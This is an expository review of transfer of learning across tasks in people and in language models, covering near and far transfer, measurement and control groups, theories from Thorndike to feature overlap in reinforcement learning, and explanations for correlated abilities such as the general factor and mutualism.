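# Cross-domain transfer of learning gains in people and machines

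## What transfer of learning means and how it is measured

Transfer of learning is the effect of learning one task on how well a learner does another, or how fast they learn it. Psychologists have argued about it for more than a century. Perkins and Salomon (1992) observe in *Transfer of Learning* that pupils learn in classrooms, from exercise books and simplified tasks, and that education achieves its goals only if this learning carries over to home and work. Machine learning researchers use the term for the same effect in computer programs that learn from data.

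Suppose a nine-year-old joins a chess club. After a year she plays better chess, as expected, but her parents may also hope for other gains, such as better marks in arithmetic. Now suppose a company takes a language model (a program that has learned from a huge body of text to continue a piece of writing, and so to answer questions) and trains it further on mathematics problems. Its mathematics scores go up, and the company would like to know whether it has also become better at reading contracts or finding faults in software, which were not part of that training.

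People make three different claims about cases like these and often confuse them. The weakest claim is that the abilities are correlated. For example, children who are good at chess tend to be good at arithmetic, and models with high mathematics scores tend to have high scores in law. Human test scores correlate so widely that psychologists summarise the pattern with a single statistical dimension, the general factor. Chess and arithmetic could be correlated even if chess lessons did nothing for arithmetic, because quick children may be more likely to join a chess club and stay. Likewise, a developer with more computing power can build a model that is better at both mathematics and law without either subject having helped the other.

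A stronger claim is that training one ability improves another, for example, that chess lessons make a child better at arithmetic than she would have been without them. This comparison matters because she would have improved at arithmetic that year anyway.

The most ambitious claim about training is that it makes a person faster at learning new things in general, whether French or the piano. Psychologists call this learning to learn. *Transfer Learning in Humans*, a literature review posted on an internet forum, sets a demanding criterion for it. After the training, an average adult should learn skills from some broad set much faster than they otherwise would, and doing the training and then learning the skills should take less effort than learning the skills without the training.

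Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. People with better working memory, the capacity to hold a few items in mind while using them, tend to be better at analogies, and *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* reports a direct test of whether working memory causes that skill. Volunteers practised working-memory tasks and improved, even on a spatial memory test they had not practised, but they got no better at analogies. This could be because something else underlies both abilities, or because the training was too short or the group too small to show an effect.

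### Near, far and negative transfer

Near transfer is transfer to tasks that closely resemble the trained one. Perkins and Salomon give the example of a garage mechanic who repairs the engine of a new car model designed much like the old ones. Far transfer is transfer to tasks that share little with the trained one on the surface, and their example is a chess player who takes the advice to control the centre of the board and applies it to investing or politics. Even ordinary learning involves a little transfer, since a pupil never shows what she has learned in exactly the conditions in which she learned it, but people only call it transfer when the conditions differ enough to be interesting.

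The distinction between near and far transfer applies to machines with little change. *Transfer Learning Through Analogy In Games* (2011) calls transfer near when a program can reuse a solution almost verbatim, and far when only a deeper abstraction carries over.

Near transfer does not necessarily mean that the underlying skill has improved. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* points out that a score on a similar task can also rise because the learner has picked up a strategy that works on both tasks. For example, someone who practises remembering digits may learn to group them in threes, which raises their score on other digit tests but doesn't help them remember faces.

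Negative transfer is a loss on one task caused by learning another. It can happen when someone who learned to drive on the right moves to a country that drives on the left, or when someone uses the word order of their own language in a foreign one. Perkins and Salomon think negative transfer usually causes trouble only in the early stages of learning something, because people correct for it with experience. In neural networks, such as language models, researchers worry more about forgetting, where later training damages an ability the network already had.

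Researchers have no agreed way to separate near transfer from far transfer. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, a systematic review, notes that there appears to be no official way to decide, and counts gains on a broad set of working-memory tests as far transfer from a working-memory game. The British Psychological Society's article *No "far transfer"*, which reports little or no far transfer from chess, music or memory training, treats gains on other memory tasks as arguably near. Similar results can therefore count as far transfer in one review but not in another. It also matters who judges how similar two tasks are, because an expert's rating may miss the similarity that learners perceive. The Learning Scientists' *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer* describes work by Menendez (2026) in which this perceived similarity predicted transfer.

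### Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy

In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blame this vagueness for the lack of progress in a century of debate. Researchers who disagreed about far transfer were often comparing different things. Barnett and Ceci propose describing every study along nine dimensions.

Three of the nine dimensions concern what transfers. The learner may have acquired a fixed procedure or a general principle. The change in performance may be in speed, accuracy or approach. The new task may prompt the learner to use the old knowledge, or the learner may have to remember it and notice that it applies. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging* summarizes Barnett and Ceci as expecting transfer to be most likely when the learner applies a deep general principle to a specific task, when the two tasks make similar demands, and when there is little to remember.

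The other six concern the context: the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social setting, and the modality (reading, speaking, handling objects and so on). Practice problems followed by a mixed quiz in the same classroom the next day are near on all six. Using what one learned from a childhood of chess to run a political campaign is far on all six. Many real cases are near on some dimensions and far on others. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, gives the example of a student who takes an introductory course that covers genetics and then, over the winter break, talks with a relative about the chance that the relative's baby will have brown eyes.

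| Context | Practice problems, then a quiz | Genetics course, then a family conversation | Childhood chess, then a political campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Near: same topic | Near: same topic | Far: board game to politics |
| Place | Near: same classroom | Far: classroom to family gathering | Far: club room to campaign office |
| Time | Near: one day | Near: same term | Far: decades |
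| Purpose | Near: study both times | Far: study to family life | Far: play to work |
| Social setting | Near: alone both times | Near: one person to another | Far: single opponent to large team |
| Modality | Near: written both times | Far: reading and exams to talk | Far: moving pieces to speech and writing |

The ratings still rest on judgement. *Transfer* uses the taxonomy to explain why one experiment succeeded and another failed. In Butler (2010), students applied what they had learned about bat wings to a new design for aeroplanes. In Wooldridge and colleagues (2014), students failed to transfer knowledge from one idea to another within the same section of a textbook chapter on evolution. According to the review, bats and aeroplanes are relatively near in the knowledge domain, and the two evolutionary ideas are much farther apart. That may be right, but many people would have guessed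 the opposite. The taxonomy is much more useful when researchers fix the ratings beforehand, because if they rate the distance after seeing the results, they may end up calling whatever transferred "near".

### Two ways to measure transfer

Researchers usually measure transfer by testing people on task B, training them on task A, and testing them on B again to see whether they improved. Some then express the gain on B as a percentage of the gain on A. *The time course and characteristics of procedural learning in schizophrenia patients* reports an experiment of this kind, in which patients and healthy volunteers practised one sequence of responses for days and then tried a new one. A figure of 100% would mean they had learned nothing specific to the practised sequence. In a group of only about a dozen people, the slower performers carried over more than 80% of their gain and the faster ones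 less than 40%, so the faster performers' learning was more specific to the sequence they had practised.

The alternative is to measure savings, the reduction in the time or practice someone needs to learn task B. If a novice needs 40 hours to learn to drive a truck and someone who already drives a car needs 30, the saving is (40 − 30) / 40, or 25%. For a language model, the equivalent of hours is the number of training examples or amount of computing it needs to reach a given score.

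The two methods can give different results. A student who has just taken algebra may do no better than her classmates on a physics exam, because she has never studied physics, but still learn physics faster next term. A test of untrained performance would miss that. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (2005) argues that traditional measures miss some transfer for similar reasons. But savings are easy to overstate if one ignores the time spent on the earlier training. If learning to drive the car took 45 hours, it would be a poor way to save 10 hours on the truck. It would save time overall only if it cut 10 hours from the training for each of at least five different vehicles, so a claim about learning to learn needs evidence from many new tasks.

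### Effect sizes and control groups

Tests use different scales, so researchers usually report a difference between groups as an effect size, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, a difference of 6 points is an effect size of 0.40.

In a hypothetical trial of a training programme, the trained group gains 0.40 standard deviations on a test it did not practise. Part of that is retest gain, because people tend to do better the second time they sit a test, when they know the format and make fewer silly mistakes. To estimate the retest gain, the researchers add a passive control group, which sits both tests with no training in between. This group gains 0.25, so the apparent effect of the programme is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 standard deviations.

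But the trained group also got attention from the staff, a regular routine and a reason to expect improvement. An active control group gets all of this too, through an equally engaging activity that lacks the supposed active ingredient. If the active control group gains 0.35, the effect of the ingredient is 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05, or less than one point on the 15-point scale. Even if all three groups are reported honestly, a reader who sees only the trained group's gain will overestimate the effect eightfold.

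An effect that small is also hard to detect. Researchers who compare only final scores need about 700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 6,300 per group for an effect of 0.05. A good pretest reduces those numbers, but not to the size of a typical laboratory study. In the experiment on working memory and analogy, 25 trained people improved by 0.62 standard deviations on the unpractised spatial memory test and 26 people in the control group improved by 0.27, which leaves roughly 0.35 for the training. Groups of that size can reliably detect a difference in final scores only if it is around 0.8 or larger, so the experiment is weak evidence both for the memory gain and for the absence of a gain in analogies.

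Researchers also disagree about whether it makes sense to summarise far transfer in one number. *Transfer Learning in Humans* describes a year-long thinking course for 895 Venezuelan school pupils that had effect sizes of 0.43, 0.35 and 0.11 on three tests of general ability. Barnett and Ceci consider a single effect size for far transfer misguided because studies differ on so many dimensions. *Cognitive Training*, a later review of meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many trials), puts the overall far-transfer effect of cognitive training at zero, with little or no true variation between types of training. If that is correct, the average is informative for the kinds of training programme that were pooled, but it would not settle the matter for a year of schooling or for machines.

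### How a language model is made, and why it is easier to test

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next word or word fragment across an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems that a computer can mark, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the successful kind of attempt more likely.

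Developers can save a copy of a model's weights at any point, so they can give the same contract-reading test to the model before and after its mathematics training. The saved copy does not learn from taking the test unless someone trains it on the questions, so there is no retest gain to subtract. Developers can also start two identical copies from the same point, train one on mathematics and the other on something else, and compare them. Psychologists cannot isolate the effect of chess lessons on a child this way, because the child gets some practice from the test itself, matures during the year of lessons, and has no identical copy who spent the year learning something else.

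Some of the problems with measuring transfer in people also arise with language models. If the training text contains the test questions or close variants of them, a high score reflects memory. A model trained on mathematics may also do better on a law test because it has learned to write out longer reasoning or to put its answer where the marking program checks for it. The equivalent of an active control group is a second copy of the model given the same amount of training on other material. Without that copy, a before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as a chess trial with no active control group.

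## Theories of why a gain would or would not spread

Philosophers and researchers have proposed several things a learner might carry from one task to another: stronger mental faculties, shared habits, principles, small steps of thought and, for neural networks, shared weights. Each would make a gain spread to a different set of tasks, so evidence of which tasks improve could count against any of these theories.

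### Formal discipline and identical elements

According to the oldest theory, hard study strengthens the mind as a whole, much as exercise strengthens a muscle. Educators called this formal discipline, and Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, traces it back to Plato. It was popular around 1900, when people expected Latin and other difficult subjects to develop general skills of learning and attention, according to a chapter on learning by the US National Academies. On this view, the content of a subject hardly matters. Latin grammar would benefit even a pupil who never uses Latin, because the effort improves faculties that she later applies to contracts or engine faults.

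The theory that hard subjects train the mind predicts that pupils who take Latin will improve more than similar pupils who don't on almost any test that requires thinking. The psychologist Edward Thorndike compared pupils' autumn and spring scores and found equal gains, according to AFT's *Ask the Cognitive Scientist*, a column for teachers. That result counts against the claim that any hard subject will do, but the claim that some particular subject trains the mind needs its own test. AFT notes that in the 1960s computer programming took over from Latin as the subject that was supposed to teach logical thinking. Mutualism, a theory that psychologists proposed to explain the correlations between abilities, also predicts that growth in one ability helps others grow.

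Thorndike's own theory, which he published with Robert Woodworth in 1901, was much less hopeful. Under it, learning one task helps with another only to the extent that the two contain identical elements. Latin makes French easier because many of the words are similar, and arithmetic helps with physics because physics problems contain arithmetic. Latin would do nothing for geometry unless the two shared some element. A reliable gain between tasks with no common elements would refute the theory, as would the absence of a gain between tasks with many.

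It is hard to say what an element is. The National Academies chapter *Transfer* suggests that Thorndike may have meant mental elements, although readers usually took him to mean links between a stimulus and a response. The chapter also warns against circular reasoning. If a researcher observes transfer and then looks for the element that must have caused it, she will always find one, so no result can count against the theory. Barnett and Ceci's ratings of distance have the same weakness when researchers make them after seeing the results.

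### Principles

Charles Judd, a contemporary of Thorndike, thought that what transfers is a principle the learner has understood. His example was throwing darts at a target under water. Light bends at the surface, so the target is not where it appears to be. A boy who only practises can learn how far from the apparent target to aim, but that correction will be wrong once the water is shallower. If he understands refraction, he has a reason to expect the correction to change and can work out in which direction.

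Judd's theory predicts specifically that understanding a principle helps when the task changes. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* recounts that an explanation of refraction made no significant difference to Judd's pupils at first, and helped only when the depth changed. This fits the theory, because a fixed correction is good enough at a fixed depth. If the explanation had not helped at the new depth either, the result would have counted against the theory.

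Judd's theory, often presented as the rival of identical elements, conflicts with it mainly if principles don't count as elements. If elements are movements of the arm, throwing at one depth differs from throwing at another, and the theory of identical elements has trouble explaining why the lesson helped. If a principle can be an element, the two tasks share it. The theories still differ on what the learner has to do. A shared habit can work without anyone noticing it, but a principle helps only if the learner remembers it and sees that it applies, so a learner can understand a principle well and still fail to transfer it. *Transfer* reports that people rarely used a memorised story to solve an analogous problem unless someone hinted at the connection.

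### Production rules and smaller steps

In the 1980s, psychologists who simulated human thinking on computers made the idea of identical elements more precise. *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (Singley and Anderson, 1989) proposed that the elements of a skill are production rules, which pair a condition with an action, such as "if the goal is to delete this line, press control-k". A learner usually starts with facts she can put into words (push in the clutch, lift the right foot) and with practice turns them into rules she applies automatically. If two tasks use the same rule, practising one task strengthens the rule for both.

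A researcher can now write down the rules for each task and count the shared rules before training anyone. *Transfer* describes a set of 107 rules that Singley and Anderson wrote to simulate work in three text editors. Some rules applied to all three editors, some to two and some to only one. The theory would fail if people's savings in learning a second editor were unrelated to the number of rules it shared with the first.

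The production-rule theory also explains some failures of transfer that are puzzling on other theories. A production rule runs in one direction, from condition to action, so being able to use a piece of knowledge in one way doesn't guarantee being able to use it in another. *Transfer* cites experiments in which practice at working out what functions in the programming language LISP would do helped people evaluate other functions but not write them, and practice at writing functions did not help with evaluating them. On the production-rule account, evaluating and writing functions are largely separate skills, even though they look like two halves of one.

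However, the rules turned out to be too large. In Singley and Anderson's experiment, people used text editors for three hours a day over six days. Two of the programs, ED and EDT, were line editors, in which the user types commands to change one line at a time. The third, Emacs, shows a page of text on the screen. The researchers measured transfer as a share of the improvement that practice on the new editor would have produced. For example, people starting with ED needed 115 seconds per edit on the first day. On the third day, people who switched to ED after two days of EDT needed 46 seconds, and people who had used ED all along needed 44. Transfer was therefore (115 − 46) / (115 − 44), or 97%.

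Taatgen compares the human results with two predictions, one from counting shared production rules and one from his own simulation. The figures below cover only the time people spent planning an edit, because most of the learning took place during planning.

| Part of the edit | Switch | People | Shared production rules | Taatgen's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
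| Finding the line | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| Finding the line | ED or EDT to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Changing the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| Changing the line | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| Changing the line | ED or EDT to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

Production rules correctly predict that the two line editors help each other more than either helps with Emacs, but they account for only about half of the transfer to Emacs. Taatgen argues that they fall short because each rule mixes the general pattern of a step with details of the task, such as which key to press. He breaks the rules into much smaller steps, each of which either compares two pieces of information in the mind or copies one to another place. His simulation has 1,188 comparing steps and 504 copying steps. None of them refers to particular content, and details such as key names are stored separately.

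At first the simulation has to fetch every small step from memory, which is slow. When two steps repeatedly occur in sequence, it combines them into one, and then merges these combined steps into larger ones. Many of the intermediate combinations are still general, so other tasks can use them. The simulation builds in the task's details only at the end, which produces a fast rule that is useful for a single task.

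Tasks that look very different can share a lot in this way. Taatgen's example is counting from 2 to 5 and answering the question "Is a canary an animal?" To count, the simulation puts the starting number in working memory, says it, and retrieves the next number from long-term memory. It gets 3, checks whether this is the end number, and repeats the process because it isn't. To answer the question about the canary, it puts "canary" in working memory and retrieves the category a canary belongs to. It gets "bird", checks whether this is the category in the question, and repeats the process until it reaches "animal". The tasks differ in the kind of fact they retrieve and in how they end, but the loop is the same. Once the simulation has learned to count, it needs only one more combination to master the opening step of the canary task, instead of building that step from nothing.

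Taatgen's theory does not predict transfer between all tasks, even though every task involves comparing and copying, because a learner already has these smallest steps and gains only from new combinations of them. This suggests that an adult who has spent decades counting, searching and checking may have few useful general combinations left to learn, in which case a training programme would have little to offer her even if it shares many steps with the rest of her life. The theory also predicts that transfer shrinks as practice goes on, because later practice mostly produces rules tied to one task. Taatgen's simulation shows this when he varies the training on ED from one to four blocks of 240 edits. If people's transfer kept growing with long practice on a single task, that would be evidence against the theory.

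The better fit in the table is less impressive than a prediction made in advance, because Taatgen built his simulation almost thirty years after the human results were published. The simulation covers only half the kinds of edit that people made. It also rearranges the steps of a new task to maximise their overlap with old ones, on the assumption that people try to reuse what they know.

### Shared weights in neural networks

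A neural network has a series of internal representations of its input, rather than a list of rules to compare. These representations are patterns of numbers that stand for features of the input. A network that recognises photographs, for instance, may have features for edges and textures, which are as useful for recognising lorries as for recognising cats. If training on cats improves the edge features, a network that later learns to recognise lorries has less to learn. To test this, researchers can copy the features from a network trained on cats into a second network and see whether it learns to recognise lorries from fewer examples than a network that starts with random features.

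The same sharing can do harm. Suppose a tiny network computes a score for each question, and the higher the score, the more likely it is to write out its working before answering. The score is a weighted sum of two features, one for questions with several conditions and one for questions with numbers in them. Both weights start at 0. A mathematics problem has both features, and training on it raises each weight by 0.25, so its score rises to 0.5.

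A question about a contract may have several conditions but no numbers, while a request to repeat a telephone number has numbers but no conditions. The total for each rises to 0.25. If writing out the working helps with contracts, this is positive transfer. The user asking for the telephone number wants only the number, so the same change in the weights makes that response worse. A greeting has neither feature, so its total stays at 0.

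The network's output on the contract question changed half as much as its output on the mathematics problem because the contract question has half of that problem's features. This proportion, the feature overlap, determines how much of a change carries over but not whether the change helps. The contract question and the telephone number have the same overlap with the mathematics problem, yet the change helps only one of them. A network with entirely separate weights for each task would avoid interference, but it would also get no transfer.

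### The no-free-lunch theorems

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that no learner can be good at everything. David Wolpert proved one for learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready proved similar ones for search in 1997. Under the learning theorem, any two learning methods do equally well on average on inputs that were not in the training data, if every possible way of assigning the right answers gets equal weight.

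This is easy to check in a small case. Suppose somebody has learned which of five mushrooms are poisonous and has to guess about three more. Each of the three could be poisonous or edible, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds. Whatever she guesses about a given mushroom, she is right in four worlds and wrong in the other four. She therefore averages 1.5 correct out of 3, the same as if she had flipped a coin. An experienced botanist can't do better, because the average includes all the worlds in which a mushroom's appearance is unrelated to whether it is poisonous.

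If every possible second task is equally likely whatever the first task was, the first task carries no information about the second, so training on the first does not help with the second on average.

The theorems are correct, but they have little bearing on real learners because real tasks are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks. Almost every possible assignment of answers has no pattern. For example, fewer than one in a thousand sequences of 100 binary digits can be encoded in under 90. The tasks people set themselves come from a world in which objects persist, causes precede effects, similar mushrooms tend to have similar chemistry, and recipes and contracts share a grammar. A learner whose assumptions fit such regularities could improve at every task anybody cares about and do worse only on patternless tasks that nobody sets. So the theorems allow broad transfer, but only through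 something the tasks have in common, and they don't show how much two subjects such as mathematics and law have in common.

### The strategy-selection model

A language model may also improve in a field without learning a new skill. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) develop a mathematical model in which reinforcement learning only changes how often a language model uses strategies it already has. The language model first selects one of a fixed set of strategies, such as simplifying an equation or searching through every case, and then carries it out. Its chance of success is the chance of selecting a strategy that works for the problem multiplied by the chance of carrying it out correctly, added up over all the strategies that work.

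Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so on the training problems it raises the probability of every strategy that works. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the base model, the language model before this training. Cheng and colleagues assume a penalty that is very small but not zero. It has little effect on which strategies training favors, but it keeps those strategies in the same proportions to one another as in the base model.

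The new preferences reach other tasks through feature overlap, which the paper defines as it does in the tiny network example. On a new task, each strategy's score is the sum of the overlaps between that task and the training problems the strategy solves. The probabilities of all but the highest-scoring strategies fall toward zero. The final probabilities are the base model's probabilities for the highest-scoring strategies, scaled up to add to 1.

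Suppose that on a new task the base model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training eliminates C and scales up the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. Their combined probability was 0.8, so A rises to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and B to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The same training can then help or hurt, depending on which strategy the new task needs. If it needs B, the chance of choosing the right strategy rises from 0.3 to 0.375, which looks like modest transfer. If it needs C, the chance falls from 0.2 to 0, which looks like forgetting.

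| Strategy the new task needs | Before training | After training that favours A and B | After training that favours A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

These are probabilities of choosing the right strategy, and the language model may still carry it out incorrectly. If it carries out B correctly 80% of the time, its success rate on a task that needs B rises from 0.24 to 0.30.

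The last column of the table shows that B's gain is fragile, because B survives only if it ties with A for the most votes. Suppose A and B both solve two training problems, each of which has an overlap of 0.2 with the new task. Each strategy then has a vote total of 0.4. If the developer adds a third problem that has an overlap of 0.1 and that only A can solve, A's total rises to 0.5 and B eventually disappears. Removing the penalty for drifting would have a similar effect, since only the most likely of the working strategies would then survive. Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples that all use A would also have a similar effect, because imitation reinforces only the strategies in the examples. Cheng and colleagues offer this as a reason why supervised fine-tuning tends to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

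The zeros in the table are limits that real training approaches but does not reach. Suppose training has halved the probability of C on a training problem, from 0.2 to 0.1, and the ratio of A to B has not changed. On a new task with the same starting probabilities and an overlap of 0.5, C has fallen only to about 0.14 and B has risen to about 0.32. A weak overlap delays the change, but the result is the same as with a strong overlap if training lasts long enough and the penalty is small enough. With zero overlap, the probabilities on the new task do not change. A heavier penalty stops the process early. If the language model always carries out its strategies correctly, a penalty with a weight of 1 would leave C at about 0.08 and B at about 0.34, even with full overlap.

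Several of the paper's assumptions are unrealistic. Every task draws on the same finite library of strategies. The features stay frozen during training, whereas in practice training can change the weights that produce them. The training problems have no feature overlap with one another, though the paper says a weaker condition would be enough. The calculation of success on the new task also assumes that training does not affect how well the language model carries out a strategy there, which excludes what most people would call getting better at something. The theoretical model therefore shows that new preferences would be enough to produce both transfer and forgetting, but it can't show that real gains consist only of new preferences.

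The clearest evidence against the reweighting model would be a strategy that the trained model uses and the base model never does. This is hard to establish because reweighting can make a rare strategy common. If the base model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 0.009, 0.001 and 0.99, training that favours A and B over C can raise B from one answer in a thousand to one in ten. Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of answers after training used a strategy missing from 16 answers by the base model to the same question, but a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers about 72% of the time. Finding out whether a strategy is new would take a far larger sample.

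A second test would be to measure the overlap between tasks and use it to predict which will improve. The paper describes its results on real language models as compatible with the theory's qualitative predictions, which is weaker support. Until someone makes such predictions in advance, feature overlap is open to the same charge of circularity as Thorndike's elements.

### Shared parts and surface similarity

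All these theories except formal discipline predict that a gain will spread to tasks that use the part that improved. They differ on whether that part is a habit, a principle, a loop of small steps or a direction in a network's weights. None of them gives much reason to predict transfer from surface similarity, and two experiments described in *Transfer* show that a gain can fail to spread between tasks that look alike and can spread between tasks that look different.

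In a study by MacKay (1982), people who spoke both English and German repeated a sentence 12 times, as fast as they could, and then said it in the other language. They said the translation as fast as the last repetition, although the sounds and mouth movements were completely different. MacKay's explanation is that practice made the speakers faster at processing the meaning, which was new to them and shared by both versions, and that they had nothing left to gain on the sounds, which they had practised for years in both languages. By contrast, knowing the words doesn't help much when writing with the wrong hand, because the hand is unpractised.

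In the second experiment, by Logan and Klapp (1992), people did sums with letters, such as deciding whether A + 2 = D. At first they seemed to count through the alphabet, and each extra step took them 486 milliseconds. After 12 sessions of nearly 500 problems, it took 45 milliseconds. Then they did the same task with ten new letters, and the time per step rose almost to where it had started. They had apparently stopped counting and begun to remember the answers, which didn't help with the new letters.

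A prediction about transfer has to name what the two tasks share, preferably before anyone sees the results. Chess lessons could help a child with arithmetic if they teach her to check her opponent's replies before moving and she starts to check her sums as well, but not if she learns only a set of openings. A language model that learns from mathematics to write out its working could get better at contracts and worse at repeating telephone numbers, even though telephone numbers look more like mathematics than contracts do.

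## Correlations between abilities in people and in AI models

If two tasks share parts, a person or model that does those parts well should do well on both tasks, so scores on the two should be correlated. Test scores are much easier to collect than the results of training, and researchers have them for many thousands of people and hundreds of language models. In both groups, almost every ability correlates positively with almost every other. These correlations suggest that learning gains could transfer, but several mechanisms would produce them, and under some of those mechanisms training one ability does not improve the others.

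### The positive manifold and the general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across many populations and kinds of test. They call it the positive manifold, meaning that every test correlates positively with every other. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect positive one.

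To summarise the pattern, a psychologist starts with the correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between every pair of tests. She uses it to find the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. Its eigenvalue is the amount of variation it captures, on a scale where each test contributes 1. If ten tests all correlate 0.5 with one another, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the first component captures 55% of the variation in the ten scores and each of the other nine captures 5%. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would capture 10%.

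Factor analysis is a similar method that excludes the variation specific to each test, including measurement error. On the same ten tests, it would give a general factor accounting for 50% of the total variation. Each test's loading, which is its correlation with that factor, would be about 0.71.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the general factor, g, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in human test scores. It hardly depends on which tests psychologists choose, since general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95. This makes g a reliable summary of the correlations between tests, but it doesn't establish whether anything in the mind corresponds to g.

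### Three explanations and what they predict about training

Spearman attributed the correlations to a common cause, a kind of mental energy that people use on every test and have in different amounts. Later psychologists have proposed processing speed, working memory, brain size or the efficiency of neurons instead, but none of these is generally accepted as the single cause.

Suppose a person's score on each test is 0.7 times her general ability, g, plus something specific to that test, all in standard deviations. Scores on any two tests then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is about what psychologists observe. A treatment that raised g by one standard deviation would raise every score by 0.7. Arithmetic lessons that improved only the part specific to arithmetic would leave chess and vocabulary scores unchanged. So if Spearman was right, abilities can be highly correlated without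 any transfer between them.

Godfrey Thomson and Thorndike, who had already proposed identical elements as the basis of transfer, both explained the correlations without assuming a general ability. On their account, each test uses a large sample of small mental processes, and the samples overlap. If an arithmetic test and a chess test each use 100 independent and equally important processes and share 50 of them, their scores correlate 0.5. Arithmetic lessons help with chess if they improve some of the shared processes. Lessons that improve a random selection of the arithmetic processes raise chess scores half as much as arithmetic scores on average, while lessons that improve only the 50 processes chess doesn't use leave chess scores unchanged.

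In 2016, Kovacs and Conway proposed a modern version called process overlap theory, in which some processes matter much more than others. For example, most tests require people to control their attention, so poor attention control can lower someone's scores even if her verbal skills are excellent. Training that improved her attention control should raise her scores on many tests, while more vocabulary lessons would help little on tests she fails through inattention.

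Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to the sampling account. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should use few processes. Second, how similar two tasks seem doesn't always match how strongly scores on them correlate. Searching a picture and searching one's memory seem unrelated but correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys a single ability, whereas damage to shared processes should impair abilities generally. The second objection is the weakest because it assumes that we can see which tasks share processes. The experiments with letter sums and bilingual speakers suggest that we can't do this reliably.

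The third explanation is mutualism, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) proposed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. They compare the mind to a lake. An ecologist who measured the water, plants and fish in many lakes might find that some lakes are better than others in every respect, and a statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality from those measurements. But this factor may have no single cause, because the parts of an ecosystem can support one another. Abilities may also support one another. A better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn help her use her memory more efficiently.

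In the mathematical model, each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off. For two abilities, the growth of the first is:

dx₁/dt = a₁x₁(1 − x₁/K₁) + a₁M·x₁x₂/K₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the current levels of the abilities, a₁ is a growth rate, K₁ is the level the first ability would reach on its own, and M is how much the other ability helps. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by a₁x₁ and rearranging gives x₁ = K₁ + M·x₂, and in the same way x₂ = K₂ + M·x₁.

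Suppose both abilities would reach 10 on their own and M is 0.2. Together they each settle at 12.5, since 12.5 = 10 + 0.2 × 12.5. If K₁ alone rises to 11, the first ability settles at 13.54 and the second at 12.71, gains of 1.04 and 0.21. In this model, a lasting gain in one ability causes a gain in the other, but only a fifth as large.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. In the first, the limits K were independent of one another and the abilities did not help each other, and the correlations between abilities were close to zero. In the second, the abilities again did not help each other, but each person's limits were correlated, as if they had a common cause. In the third, the limits were independent, but every ability helped every other with a strength of 0.05. The second and third populations both had correlations of about 0.5 and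 a single general factor.

In the last population, transfer is small even though the correlation between abilities is high. In the model's equations, raising the limit of one ability by a standard deviation lifts that ability by 0.84 standard deviations and each of the other 15 by only 0.14. A forecast based on the correlation of 0.5 would have been 0.42. A trial would need hundreds of people in each group to detect a gain of 0.14 on a particular test. But the 15 gains add up to two and a half times the gain in the trained ability, so a trial could easily miss most of the benefit.

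The model also suggests that some gains will fade. An ability's final level depends on the limits and on how much the abilities help one another, but not on its starting level or growth rate. In the two-ability example, if coaching raises the first ability to 14 without changing its limit, K₁, the second rises a little, and both return to 12.5 after the coaching stops. Van der Maas and colleagues think of the limits mainly as biological constraints, such as the size and speed of neural systems, and it is not obvious which kinds of lesson would change those.

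| Explanation | Why scores correlate | What arithmetic lessons do for chess |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Every test uses the same general resource | Nothing, unless they raise the general resource |
| Overlapping samples | Tests use some of the same processes | Help to the extent that they improve processes chess also uses |
| Mutualism | Abilities help each other grow | Help a little, and lastingly only if they change a limit or the help between abilities |

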